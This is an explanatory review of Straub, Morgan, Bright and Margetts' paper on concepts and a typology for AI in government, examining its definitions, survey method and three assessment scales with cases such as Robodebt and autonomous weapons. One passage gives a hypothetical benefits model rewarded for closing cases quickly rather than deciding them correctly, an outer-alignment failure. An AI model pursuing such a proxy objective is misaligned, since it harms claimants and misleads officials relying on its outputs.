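# "Artificial intelligence in government: Concepts, standards, and a unified framework" by Straub, Morgan, Bright and Margetts

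## The problem the paper addresses and its definition of AI in government

*Artificial intelligence in government*, by Vincent Straub, Deborah Morgan, Jonathan Bright and Helen Margetts, is a paper on how to describe and compare the AI systems that public bodies use. It came out of the public policy work of the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, and *Government Information Quarterly* published it on 7 November 2023. Straub and his colleagues argue that social scientists and computer scientists study the same systems but use vocabularies that rarely overlap. The paper proposes three concepts for describing any such system: operational fitness (roughly, whether it works, and works better than the alternatives), epistemic alignment (whether the people concerned know enough about it) and normative divergence (how far its behaviour departs from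 formal standards and from what people accept). These concepts are the axes of a typology, which classifies systems by where they fall on each one.

The preprint server arXiv has two versions of the paper, which differ in method and terminology. For the first, dated 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Straub and colleagues mapped 37 core concepts and 70 related terms from the literature. For the final version, dated 25 October 2023, they clustered 69 terms by how often the terms occur together. They also renamed two of the three concepts, changing "epistemic completeness" to "epistemic alignment" and "normative salience" to "normative divergence". The final version corresponds to the journal article, which had 73 citations in the SciVal database by July 2026.

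### The case for a shared vocabulary

"Artificial intelligence in government" starts from the fact that governments are already trying out AI. It cites David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that 45% of US federal agencies had experimented with the technology. Experimenting is a low bar for adoption, and the paper describes government use worldwide as being in an early phase. It argues that this is a reason to act now, because the ideas officials settle on at this stage will shape what governments expect of AI.

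Straub and colleagues next claim that the disciplines work in relative isolation. Ethicists have contributed the term "explicability", and the lawyer Sandra Wachter has contributed "artificial immutability", for algorithmic groupings that a person can no more escape than an inborn trait. Each term suits the questions of its own field and does little harm, but confusion arises when two fields use the same word to mean different things. In the glossary of the paper's first version, "autonomous" describes a machine that reaches a goal without human intervention, while "autonomy" is related to privacy and belongs to the citizen. An engineer who reports that a benefits system has gained autonomy and a lawyer who fears that claimants have lost it could talk for some time without noticing that they mean different things.

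It is less clear how isolated the fields are, and the first version of the paper contains evidence on both sides. It reports that "explainability" has no universally accepted definition, although philosophers and psychologists have studied explanation for decades. But it describes "robustness" as commonly understood, with a consistent meaning from biology to engineering. Fairness and accountability, once topics for ethics and law, have also become thriving research areas within computer science. The fields therefore share some vocabulary, and the evidence supports the narrower premise that some central terms lack an agreed meaning, rather than general isolation.

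The third premise is that existing classifications of government AI each favour one viewpoint. Straub and colleagues conclude from this that the field needs a shared vocabulary with new, deliberately broad concepts. This last step is the weakest, because a good glossary would also clear up ambiguous words, without adding three more terms to a crowded field. But a glossary would not give academics, policymakers and engineers a way to think about the technical, legal and ethical sides of one system together, which is what they want. Whether that takes new concepts depends a good deal on how badly the older frameworks support this kind of thinking.

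### Earlier frameworks and what the authors find missing

One strand of work starts from what computers can do. Hila Mehr, then a fellow at Harvard's Ash Center, counted as AI any computer programmed or trained to do work that normally takes human intelligence. According to Route Fifty's *AI strategies for improving citizen services* (2017), Mehr's report matched AI to six kinds of government problem: resource allocation, large datasets, shortages of experts, predictable scenarios, procedural tasks and diverse data. Straub and colleagues object that such work centres on computing capability. That is true of the six categories. The same report also warned that careless use of AI could worsen problems of "service delivery, privacy, and ethics", as quoted in Federal Times' *Feds shouldn't use AI just because it's cool* (2017), but the categories don't reflect that warning.

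Justin Bullock's work on AI and bureaucracy centres on officials' discretion, the freedom to decide a case within the rules. Bullock asks what happens to that freedom when software takes over part of the task. In the first version of their paper, Straub and colleagues complain that public administration theory relies on single concepts of this sort. Discretion is useful for studying caseworkers, but it is little help in understanding a system such as GOV.UK's Related Links, which recommends other pages to readers of the British government's website and makes no decisions about anyone.

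Henrik Skaug Sætra sorts political AI into five types, according to whether it supports, assists, alleviates, augments or supplants human decision makers. This scale is useful for people concerned about who governs, but it puts two tools that assist a minister in the same class even if one is accurate and open to inspection and the other is neither.

Dellermann, Calma and colleagues (2021) present the most elaborate of the academic schemes in *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration*. It classifies hybrid intelligence systems, in which people and machines achieve better results together than either could alone and keep improving by learning from each other. They reviewed 85 articles and seven applications, including the clothing service Stitch Fix and the Go program AlphaGo, and arrived at four main dimensions (the task, the way of learning, what humans give the machine and what the machine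 gives back) with 16 sub-dimensions and 50 categories. Straub and colleagues object that trust and safety are missing. This is true only of the dimensions, since Dellermann and colleagues mention both when explaining why interpretability matters. A larger difficulty for studying government is that they wrote the scheme for developers of business applications, so it hardly covers citizens who never chose to deal with the system.

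The paper makes a different criticism of the two official frameworks, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both cover technical and social properties, but the paper argues that they keep the two apart. The danger would be that engineers take responsibility for accuracy and leave fairness to others. The paper instead adopts a socio-technical view, which treats a technology and its human and institutional setting as one system.

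Whether the charge is fair to NIST depends on the draft. The final version of the paper cites the second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, which the agency released for comment that August. The first draft, issued in March, did separate technical characteristics (accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience) from socio-technical characteristics and from guiding principles such as fairness. It listed explainability as socio-technical, though an engineer might consider it technical. NIST dropped these divisions in the second draft, which has a single list of seven interrelated elements of trustworthy AI, with none ranked above the others, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) reported. The second draft also describes AI systems as "socio-technical in nature" and ties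 bias, fairness, interpretability and privacy directly to human behaviour.

Against the document the authors cite, then, the charge fails. It fails again against NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which came out nine months before the final version of the paper and contains the phrase "inherently socio-technical". Elsewhere in the framework NIST calls all the characteristics of trustworthy AI socio-technical attributes. (By August 2026 NIST was revising the framework once more.)

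The OECD's 2022 classification is more open to this criticism, because it has separate headings for people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output, which does separate the model from the people. Yet NIST describes these five as "key socio-technical dimensions", and the OECD intends users to fill in all of them for the same system. Any classification with more than one dimension has to separate some things. Straub and colleagues also do this, putting robustness under the operational heading, explainability under the epistemic and fairness under the normative. Any advantage their framework has over the OECD's must lie in how it relates the dimensions to each other.

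### What counts as an AI system

"Artificial intelligence in government" defines an AI system as a data-driven, machine-based system that completes cognitive tasks with some autonomy and some ability to learn. NIST and the OECD also use "machine-based", but "data-driven" is a stricter condition. Nearly all software runs on data, so the term excludes something only if it means that the system's behaviour comes from patterns in data and not entirely from rules written in advance. "Cognitive tasks" are tasks such as classifying, predicting or recommending that would otherwise require human thought. This part of the definition matters later because operational fitness involves comparing the system with other agents at the same task.

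"Some autonomy" means that the system can do part of its work without a person directing each step. The paper sets no minimum. Under a standard definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, which Dellermann and colleagues quote, a program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. This definition doesn't specify when the improvement has to happen, so a model may learn only in training and then stay fixed for years of use, or it may keep adjusting while officials use it.

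The paper's definition of AI is narrower than the official one from NIST, which does not require a system to learn. NIST adapts its wording from the OECD and an international standard, and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, with varying autonomy.

Two alternative terms cover a different range of systems from the paper's "AI in government". An "algorithmic system" is anything that follows a defined procedure, including a spreadsheet formula for housing benefit. An "automated decision system" is defined by its role in a decision, whatever technique it uses. That term includes a fixed-rule benefits calculator, which the paper's definition excludes, but not GOV.UK's Related Links, which the paper counts as AI in government.

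Straub, Morgan, Bright and Margetts also introduce their own label, "AI-GOV", for an AI system in government use together with the people, rules and institutions around it. The label draws on two older ideas. The first is from Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947), which treated an organisation as a system for making decisions, in which each member works from premises that others supply, such as facts, instructions and targets. A risk score shown to a caseworker is another such premise, and its effect depends on what the caseworker is allowed to do with it. The second idea, from research on human-machine networks, is that people and machines can interact to produce results that neither would produce separately. For both reasons, studying the software alone would miss much of what the government is doing.

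The paper uses the term "affected parties" for the developers of a system, the officials who manage or operate it, and the citizens subject to it. The first version calls these citizens "end-users", which is an odd name for people who may never use the system. The paper also uses "AI-GOV" inconsistently. By definition the term covers the whole arrangement, but the typology distinguishes examples partly by the kind of model inside, separating neural networks from simpler methods such as logistic regression, and there the term seems to mean just the software.

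### Three cases

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what the definition leaves out. From 2015 the government used it to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise. In 2019 it conceded in court that averaged income alone could not support such a debt, and in July 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

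Robodebt is not an AI system under the paper's definition, because it did not learn. It was machine-based, did a task that officials had once done, and acted with a good deal of autonomy, but people had written its one disastrous rule, and it applied the rule as written. It would count as AI under Mehr's definition, which allows for programming as well as training. Scholars have not settled the question. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers count hand-coded rules as AI, but takes no position itself. It also points to benefits platforms in Florida, Texas and California that failed because of wrongly coded rules, much as Robodebt did.

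Excluding systems that do not learn is inconsistent with the rest of the framework, because none of its three concepts depends on learning. One can usefully ask whether Robodebt did its task well, who understood how it worked, and how far it strayed from the law and from what Australians would accept. Its failure also lay largely in its legal basis and the shifted burden of proof, which are the kind of surrounding conditions that the idea of AI-GOV draws attention to. The narrow definition can still be defended on the grounds that a field needs a boundary and that learned behaviour raises problems of its own, such as a model that repeats the bias in old records.

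A general-purpose language model raises a different difficulty. "Artificial intelligence in government" defines operational fitness by performance at "a specific cognitive task (or set of tasks)", and a model that can draft letters, summarise case law and write code has no specific task until somebody gives it one. This difficulty can be avoided by assessing the application rather than the model. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city built on outside models, had the clear task of telling business owners what the law requires of them. It did this badly. Rystrøm and colleagues recount that the chatbot wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and that the city had not tested it enough for that job. As an application, the chatbot fits the definition if learning in training is enough. If a system had to go on learning in use, a chatbot on a fixed model would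 not qualify, and neither would most of the risk-scoring tools that researchers in this field study.

The article takes such models into account, but its final version was finished when GPT-4 was only seven months old. It cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and early estimates of the model's effect on jobs. Its remark that the best systems can carry out a growing range of government office tasks is a judgement from autumn 2023 about models that mostly responded to people's prompts.

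Agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act on other systems, came to government later. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of Bürokratt, Estonia's public-service assistant. It began as a chatbot with hand-coded rules, and in mid-2026 its developers were still adding a language model that would search the state's databases to answer citizens' questions. They eventually want it to coordinate the agents of separate agencies. Only the upgraded version meets Straub and colleagues' definition, although to an Estonian citizen it is the same service under the same name. It easily meets every clause, which exposes a weakness in the one on autonomy, because "some autonomy" describes both an engine that suggests web pages and an agent that queries government records on its own initiative. An official would want to know which records the agent may open, what it may do without asking, and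 who can stop it halfway.

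## How the paper surveyed the literature and arrived at three concepts

The final version of *Artificial intelligence in government* takes its vocabulary from a survey of published research. Straub and colleagues collected influential articles, extracted the most prominent words from each, and looked at which words occurred together. The first version and a companion paper suggest that the three concepts came before this survey, although the final version presents them after it, which makes them look like its result.

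### From 1,000 search results to 69 concepts

Straub et al. began with seven seed articles. They searched Google Scholar with 12 terms for work published between 2018 and May 2023 and took the first 1,000 results, which came to 995 after they removed duplicates. They kept the most-cited quarter, about 249 articles. Further exclusions left 92, and adding the seed articles brought the total to 99.

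Straub and colleagues used YAKE!, a free keyword extraction program, to find the important words. According to PyPI's *YAKE! (Yet Another Keyword Extractor)*, the program doesn't need training, a dictionary or a collection of other texts. It scores words by statistics from the document itself, such as how often a word occurs. The researchers extracted ten single words per article, which gave 990 candidates, with a word counted once for each article it came from. They went through the candidates by hand and kept 69 as concepts.

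The hand selection is reasonable, because a program of this kind can't distinguish a concept such as "transparency" from a word that an author merely repeats. It is also the hardest step for another team to reproduce, since two careful readers could start from the same 990 candidates and finish with different lists.

Everything before that step is easy to check because the authors put their code and data online under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. The project repository's index entry on Ecosyste.ms, *article-ai-gov-framework*, lists the raw and processed search results, the code for collecting articles and extracting keywords, and the finished network file. The authors also invite readers to repeat the search in Google Scholar, but this is a weaker check than using the saved results because Google Scholar's rankings and citation counts keep changing.

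### Which concepts occur together

A co-occurrence network is a diagram with a dot for each concept and a line between any two concepts that occur in the same article. Suppose one article contains "trust", "ethics" and "transparency", and another contains "trust" and "adoption". "Trust" then has three links, "ethics" and "transparency" have two each, and "adoption" has one. With enough articles, the network forms groups of concepts with many links to each other and few to the rest. Researchers call these groups clusters or communities, and usually interpret them as topics.

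The network in the final version has 64 of the 69 concepts and 120 links, an average of 3.75 links per concept. That is about 6% of the 2,016 possible links. A network built from ten words per article will be sparse even if the field is not fragmented, because an article can discuss two ideas at length without both reaching its top ten.

The 64 concepts fall into five clusters of 23, 22, 10, 5 and 4. The three largest contain 55 of the concepts, so dividing the field into three parts seems natural. How strongly the clusters support that division depends on how robust they are.

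Programs that look for clusters commonly try to maximise a score called modularity, Q. It compares the links inside clusters with the number that chance would put there:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number inside one cluster, d is the number of link ends belonging to that cluster's concepts, and the sum runs over all clusters. In this network m is 120, so there are 240 link ends. If the ten concepts in the third cluster had the average 3.75 links each, they would have 37.5 ends, or 15.6% of the total. We would then expect 0.156², or 2.4%, of all links to fall inside the cluster by chance. That is about three links, so finding a dozen would be a good reason to call it a cluster.

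Very different divisions of a network can have almost the same score, so *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) recommends caution with real data. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), a guide for brain researchers, adds that the single best division is impossible to find in all but trivial cases, and that common methods return divisions that are good but probably not the best. One remedy is to run the method many times and record how often each pair of concepts falls in the same cluster. Without such a check, it is hard to know whether the clusters of five and four concepts are separate topics or fragments of their larger neighbours.

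*Semantic Mapping of AI-for-Government Research* (2025), a later map of the same field, did include such checks. It used a language model to turn 3,207 abstracts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, linked the most similar abstracts, and looked for clusters of articles instead of words. It found 108 clusters, nine of them with more than 50 articles. When the researchers switched to a second language model, over 90% of cluster membership stayed the same. The nine large clusters include pandemic management, the circular economy, healthcare, education, and citizens' trust in public AI. One, on ethics and governance frameworks, resembles Straub and colleagues' normative concept, but most follow policy areas, so the literature can evidently be divided well in more than one way.

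### What the survey favours and what it leaves out

"Intelligence" and "public" come first in the ranking of words. Both were among the search terms, so articles that used them prominently were more likely to enter the sample. YAKE! makes this worse because it processes one document at a time and, unlike methods that compare documents, cannot discount a word that is common to the whole literature. The top of the ranking therefore reflects the search more than what scholars think is important.

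Single-word extraction also breaks up compound ideas. "Machine learning" becomes "machine" and "learning", and "public administration" loses the word that names the discipline. No single word in "human in the loop" carries the phrase's meaning. Cheng and Schintler (2026), in *When AI Classifies*, avoided this problem by extracting phrases of up to three words from titles and abstracts. They also found that, in Web of Science records, authors' own keywords put AI and its methods at the centre of the network, while words and phrases from titles and abstracts put governance and administration there.

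Straub and colleagues admit that the automated survey missed fairness, interpretability and controllability, which are its most serious gaps. The list they had compiled by hand for the first version included all three, with fairness under the normative heading, interpretability under the epistemic, and controllability under the operational. So the automated survey lost a relevant term from each of the three areas the framework is supposed to cover. The loss of fairness is particularly awkward because they had criticised Sætra's typology of political AI in the first version for not mentioning bias or fairness.

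Ranking by citations favours older work. An article from early 2018 had five years to collect citations before the search ended, while one from April 2023 had a few weeks. Research on ChatGPT, which was then about six months old, had little chance of reaching the top quarter. The literature has also grown a great deal since. The largest of the five collections that Cheng and Schintler assembled contains 959 publications on AI in public administration. Their median publication year is 2024, so at least half appeared after the survey's cut-off.

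The choice of database may matter just as much. The same 959 publications, which came from Web of Science, shared only two identifiable items with a collection of 494 that Cheng and Schintler drew from the open catalogue OpenAlex, using the concepts its software assigns to publications. Many of the OpenAlex records had no digital identifier, so the true overlap may be larger. Even so, two sensible searches for the same subject can return almost entirely different publications, so a survey that relies on one search engine's first 1,000 results can miss much of the relevant work.

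Straub and colleagues reply that their survey was deliberately selective and never meant to be comprehensive. This fairly answers the complaint that 99 articles are too few, since a survey of influential ideas has to be selective and citations are a defensible way to choose. It is a less convincing answer to the missing terms, because nobody decided to leave fairness out. The term was lost somewhere between the search, the extraction program and the hand selection, and the authors had to add it back from their own knowledge of the field.

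### Where the three-part division came from

The first version of the paper, written a year before the network, already had the three-part division. Its authors sorted 107 terms by hand into operational, epistemic and normative domains. Operational terms describe how a system functions, epistemic terms describe what people know about it, and normative terms express the values and entitlements people hold it to. Each core concept was listed with a quoted definition and one or more related terms, such as "resilience" for "robustness".

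| Domain | Core concepts | Related terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 15 | 27 | 42 |
| Epistemic | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Normative | 13 | 28 | 41 |

The first version presents the size of the operational domain as a notable and surprising finding, because much of the policy debate assumes that AI systems work. Its own list hardly supports this, since the operational domain has only one more term than the normative domain overall and leads by 15 to 13 among core concepts. Classifying one or two terms differently could erase either lead. The text also gives the operational total incorrectly as 41.

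The first version calls the sorting inductive, meaning that the categories should emerge from the material. But it also states that the authors identified the three domains in a preliminary scan of the literature, to guide the review. Its appendix lists separate search keywords for each domain, which yielded 8 to 15 articles per domain. A search for operational articles will find operational terms, so the review could fill the three domains with examples but was unlikely to turn up a fourth or show that two of them belonged together.

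Straub and his colleagues name three sources of inspiration for the domains. The first is public administration research on how officials' behaviour and beliefs affect performance. The second is a 2007 paper on computer security by Francien Dechesne, MohammadReza Mousavi and Simona Orzan, *Operational and Epistemic Approaches to Protocol Analysis*, whose title contains the labels "operational" and "epistemic". A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, like the one that sets up a private connection to a bank. Operational analysis means following the steps the machines take, and epistemic analysis means working out what each participant, including an eavesdropper, knows afterwards. The third source is an article by the political philosophers Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, who argue that questions about AI's social implications depend on political decisions about normative issues.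 These are respectable sources for a set of categories, but the authors brought these ideas to the literature.

Some terms fit the domains poorly. The first version puts safety in the operational domain and defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk, but it puts risk in the normative domain. Deciding which risks are unacceptable is surely normative. The authors acknowledge that some concepts have several uses. They place each term where its original meaning and usage belong, and describe this solution as pragmatic.

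They kept the domains in a companion paper for AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. In *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption*, Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023) argue that research on the social side of AI has a "relational problem", by which they chiefly mean that researchers have not worked out how their concepts relate to each other. Their main example is fairness, which computer scientists often reduce to a single mathematical measure with little reference to law, philosophy or economics.

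The AIES paper is a position paper with no new survey. Straub and colleagues offer the three domains as a checklist and decline to propose new definitions of the terms in them. A researcher studying a government recommendation engine would go through each domain, choose the concepts that matter for that system, and pick a way to measure them. The measure of accuracy might be the percentage of correct predictions, while a measure of fairness might start from the rights that the country's law protects. Straub and colleagues concede that accountability and trustworthiness could belong to the operational domain, the normative domain or both, depending on their definitions.

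The AIES paper closes with ten open questions, including how far scholars need to agree on which domain a concept belongs to and whether further domains exist. The last is how to measure the strength of the relations between concepts, which the co-occurrence network, published two months later in the final version, partly answers. The network also bears on whether further domains exist, since it produced five clusters. The final version nevertheless proposes three concepts, which correspond to the three domains of 2022.

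The network therefore illustrates a division that already existed. It shows that some of the vocabulary the authors had in mind is prominent in much-cited work and that this vocabulary has some structure, but it does not show that the structure has three parts, or that these are operational, epistemic and normative.

A co-occurrence network may not be the right tool for finding such domains. It groups words that appear in the same articles, whereas a domain groups words of a similar kind. An article on whether a more accurate model is harder to explain and less fair to minorities uses terms from all three domains, and a literature full of such articles would produce one mixed cluster. Near-synonyms such as "understandability" and "intelligibility" belong to the same domain but may seldom occur together, because most authors choose one. Even a perfect network might therefore fail to reproduce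 the three domains, and that failure would not be evidence against them.

In the first version, Straub and colleagues judge their own concepts by criteria from the political scientist John Gerring: whether one can measure them, whether the cases they cover share further properties, and whether they are useful in wider theories. Concepts can meet these criteria without coming from data. But for the survey to count as evidence, it needs a test that it could fail. Several people could independently assign each of the 64 concepts to a domain without seeing the clusters, and then check whether concepts from the same domain share a cluster more often than expected by chance. The network file needed for this is already public.

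## The three concepts and the classification built on them

The three concepts are meant to let an official or a researcher find the level of any government AI system on each one.

Straub and colleagues took their three criteria from John Gerring's 1999 article *What Makes a Concept Good?*, which also lists coherence, meaning that the attributes in a definition belong together. This is probably the hardest criterion for the three concepts to meet, because each definition in the final version combines two measurements. One is always a comparison with written standards, and the other is a comparison with rival agents, what people know, or what people accept. This becomes a problem when a system does well on one measurement and badly on the other.

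### Operational fitness

Operational fitness kept its name in the final version. It covers how closely a system's make-up and functions match codified standards for its working environment, and how far one can expect it to "outperform other agents" at a given cognitive task. These agents might be officials, older software or a competing model.

A system has basic fitness if it meets the critical benchmarks in the core standards, above all for effectiveness, meaning that it achieves its intended objectives. An intermediate system exceeds those benchmarks, especially for effectiveness and safety. An advanced system meets or exceeds the benchmarks in every standard, including reliability, usability and adaptability. Taken literally, this wording allows a system to be advanced without being intermediate, since it could meet every benchmark and exceed none. That would be easy to fix. A more serious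 problem is that the levels omit the comparison with other agents, which is half of the definition.

Suppose the benchmark for sorting benefit claims is 85% accuracy. A system that sorts 90% correctly and meets all the other benchmarks is advanced, even if the caseworkers it would replace manage 94%. A system that sorts 80% correctly falls below basic, even if the caseworkers manage only 70%. In both cases, the levels would mislead anyone deciding whether to adopt the system.

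Adding the comparison would take some care, and Straub and colleagues suggest that it may have to be "species-fair", a term from the psychologist Chaz Firestone. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains that Firestone distinguishes competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which also depends on how the tester sets the task. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises Firestone's three steps for a fair test: limit the machine as humans are limited, limit the humans as the machine is limited, and adapt the task to whoever is doing it. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why this is difficult. An algorithm that detects pedestrians never tires, while a human driver cannot set aside everything else they know about how pedestrians behave.

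A species-fair test of the benefits system might give the caseworkers and the model the same 20 facts about each claim, forbid phone calls to claimants, and allow the caseworkers regular breaks. This would be a good way to find out whether the model can judge claims, but it wouldn't be a good basis for choosing between the model and the office as it really works. If tired caseworkers make more mistakes in the afternoon, those mistakes are a real drawback of the present arrangement, and if caseworkers catch errors by phoning people, a test without phones hides a real advantage. Straub and colleagues want operational fitness to cover both competence and performance, but they don't explain which should decide the level. They also note that some government tasks are beyond humans and will need new benchmarks.

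The paper takes an analogy for fitness from Herbert Simon. Nature generates organisms and the environment tests whether they survive. Designers likewise generate and test systems, but they have purposes in mind and test for more than survival. The analogy is apt in one respect, because an organism is fit only for a particular environment, and a chatbot that handles tax questions well may be useless for immigration. But biologists learn about fitness from what survives and reproduces, whereas Straub and colleagues want to judge a system "based simply on its design". Survival is a bad guide in government anyway. Robodebt went on for years, and a system can last because its contract has years to run or because the people it harms have little influence.

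### Epistemic alignment

Straub and colleagues intend epistemic alignment to give officials evidence of whether claims about a system's operational fitness, such as that it is 90% accurate, are warranted. The final version of the paper requires that information about the system meet codified standards of knowledge sharing and that all affected parties know how the system behaves in every circumstance. The first version called the concept "epistemic completeness" and had only the requirement about information.

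The addition is worthwhile because a department can publish 400 pages of documentation that claimants learn nothing from. But nobody could satisfy it as worded. A model that reads 30 yes-or-no answers from a form has 2³⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.07 billion, and its developers will have looked at only a tiny fraction of them. A chatbot accepts any text, so nobody could even list all its possible circumstances.

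The levels are nominal, dispersed and uniform. At the nominal level, information about the system meets the critical benchmarks, especially for transparency, but knowledge of the system is incomplete. At the dispersed level, the information exceeds those benchmarks, but some affected parties know more than others. In the first version, the uniform level required complete and equally distributed knowledge, which the paper compared to "perfect information" in economics. The final version requires only that relevant knowledge be distributed appropriately. This made the top level more lenient even though the definition became stricter, so a system can now reach that level while falling far short of the definition.

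This matters for a fraud detection system, for example. Auditors should be able to see exactly how the model picks claims to investigate, but if every claimant could see the thresholds, some would keep their claims just under them. Withholding the thresholds from claimants counts against the system under the definition but may be appropriate at the uniform level. The lenient wording works better here, but it leaves somebody to decide who needs to know what, and the department that runs the system has an interest in that decision. A claimant flagged for fraud surely needs to know more than one whose claim went straight through.

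The name "epistemic alignment" is a little unfortunate, because the paper wants to stop disciplines using one word for two things, and "alignment" already has another meaning in AI safety. There it usually means getting a system to pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. The paper compares epistemic alignment with one part of that problem, outer alignment, which is the match between the objective developers give a system and what they really want from it. If developers want correct decisions from a benefits model but reward it for closing cases quickly, they have failed at outer alignment. The same model could still do well on epistemic alignment, which is about people's knowledge of the system, if everyone concerned knew that it put speed first. They would then be in a better position to complain, but the model would still have the wrong objective.

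### Normative divergence

The third concept compares a system's observed behaviour, including its consequences, with formal institutional standards and with what affected parties find acceptable. Straub and colleagues expect it to show whether the system is likely to persist in its current form. They add that researchers may often have to measure it locally because norms vary. The same software could therefore have different levels in different regions.

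The first version called this concept "normative salience" (and, in one passage, "normative variance") and defined it as the degree to which behaviour aligns with standards and perceptions. But the scale ran the opposite way, with low salience for a system that consistently aligned with both and high salience for one that broke the standards. "Salience" ordinarily means prominence, which fits the levels better than the definition did, since a system that breaks the rules tends to attract attention. The final version solved the problem by renaming the concept "normative divergence". A high level now means a large departure from the norms, so the levels did not need to change.

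Low divergence means that behaviour is consistently in line with both codified standards and people's views. Moderate divergence means that it consistently meets the standards but people's views vary. High divergence means that it does not consistently meet the standards. The table below shows the level for every combination of legality and opinion, where "lawful" means consistently meeting codified standards.

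| | Affected parties accept it | Affected parties disagree | Affected parties all reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Low | Moderate | No level fits |
| Unlawful | High | High | High |

A tax authority might lawfully use software to guess from people's holiday photographs whether they are living beyond their declared income, and everyone affected, including the officials who run it, might find this unacceptable. The system would fit none of the three levels. Low is ruled out because people reject the system, moderate because their views do not vary, and high because it breaks no codified standard. Stretching the moderate level to include it would mean treating universal rejection the same as mild disagreement.

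A flood warning system that the public loves but that keeps location data for a month longer than the law allows would have high divergence. The paper's example of high divergence is a breach of nearly universal human rights standards, so the flood warning system gets the same rating as a far more serious violation. There is a good argument for giving the law this priority, since a majority's approval shouldn't excuse a wrong done to a minority. But it means that public opinion only affects the level of systems that are already lawful, and even for those the scale doesn't cover the worst case.

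That gap makes the concept a weaker guide to whether a system will last, since a lawful system that everyone rejects would seem likely to be cancelled. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned in advance. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26 of these decisions and legal action to 19, and some involved both.

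### Twenty-seven cells and two examples

The typology has three scales with three levels each, which gives 27 cells. The best cell is advanced, uniform and low, with "low" being best for normative divergence because it is the only scale on which less is better. The typology has no total score, which is sensible, since excellent engineering shouldn't make up for illegality. Straub and colleagues used three levels instead of the usual high and low to capture more variety, and they expect future standards to use different scales.

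Straub and his colleagues fill only some of the cells with example types of system. They rely on surveys of public attitudes where possible, and otherwise on their own interpretation. Surveys can help with the normative scale, but they can't be used to determine, for example, whether a drone hits the right target.

The paper places complex lethal autonomous weapons in the advanced, nominal and high cell. "Complex" means that the system may contain components, such as neural networks, that people cannot interpret or easily reproduce. The paper's example is an armed drone that can search a city for enemy combatants and kill them. The high level requires a breach of codified standards, and it isn't clear which standard the whole category breaches, though most readers will probably agree that such a weapon belongs at the troubling end of the normative scale.

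States agree that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons. Binding international standards specifically for them were still "virtually non-existent" in March 2026, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The main forum for writing such standards is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus. In November, its review conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30 a.m., according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

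General law still rules out some of these weapons. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), discusses a draft text from the convention's expert group. The draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC considers this an expression of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so a drone that cannot tell a fighter from a shopkeeper would already be illegal. The ICRC also wants a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, and it complains that the draft does not include one. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. This risk is a strong reason for a ban,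 but normative divergence measures observed behaviour, not the risk of violations.

By the paper's own levels, then, "moderate" suits the category better, and "high" suits any particular weapon that kills unlawfully. Opinion is divided, though states are only a rough stand-in for the paper's affected parties. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters midway through the November conference, while Russia and the United States resisted. The first version's figure calls these weapons "highly contested", which describes disagreement and so also fits the moderate level.

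The combination of advanced fitness and nominal knowledge is also awkward, because epistemic alignment is supposed to show whether claims about fitness are warranted. A nominal level is therefore a reason to doubt the "advanced" rating, although a weapon can work well without the public knowing it, and its makers may keep their test results secret. The draft that the ICRC supports would require testing in realistic and varied conditions, and systems that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. An army would need much of that knowledge itself before it could show that a weapon met every benchmark for safety and reliability. The classification would be clearer if it recorded who has the knowledge, because an "advanced" rating from the manufacturer means something very different from one given by independent testers.

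Even "nominal" may be too high a rating for a secret weapon, since a system at that level still meets critical benchmarks for transparency and a secret weapon presumably does not. The scale has no level for a system about which outsiders know almost nothing. This gap also matters for civilian government, because Redden and colleagues found that in most cases public bodies do not tell people where and how they use automated decision systems.

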